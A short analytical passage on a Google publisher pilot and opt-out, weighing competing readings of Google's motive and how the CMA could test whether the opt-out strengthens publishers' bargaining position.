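Google describes the pilot as an early experiment, which is compatible with both of the other readings. The same experiment can teach Google about pricing, help it with regulators and set a precedent that publishers later use against it. There is no public evidence of Google's motive, so the fig leaf charge is better treated as a warning about how Google could use the pilot than as an explanation of why Google created it.

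The next year should partly test the CMA's view that the opt-out strengthens publishers' bargaining position. If the CMA is right, Google should have to offer more as the opt-out becomes available to more sites, especially to sites whose facts it can't get elsewhere. If payments stay the same and hardly anyone opts out, Google could say that publishers are content with the bargain, while publishers could say that they can't afford to leave. The number of opt-outs alone wouldn't settle who was right, so the CMA would also need to find out what happened to traffic at the sites that opted out.
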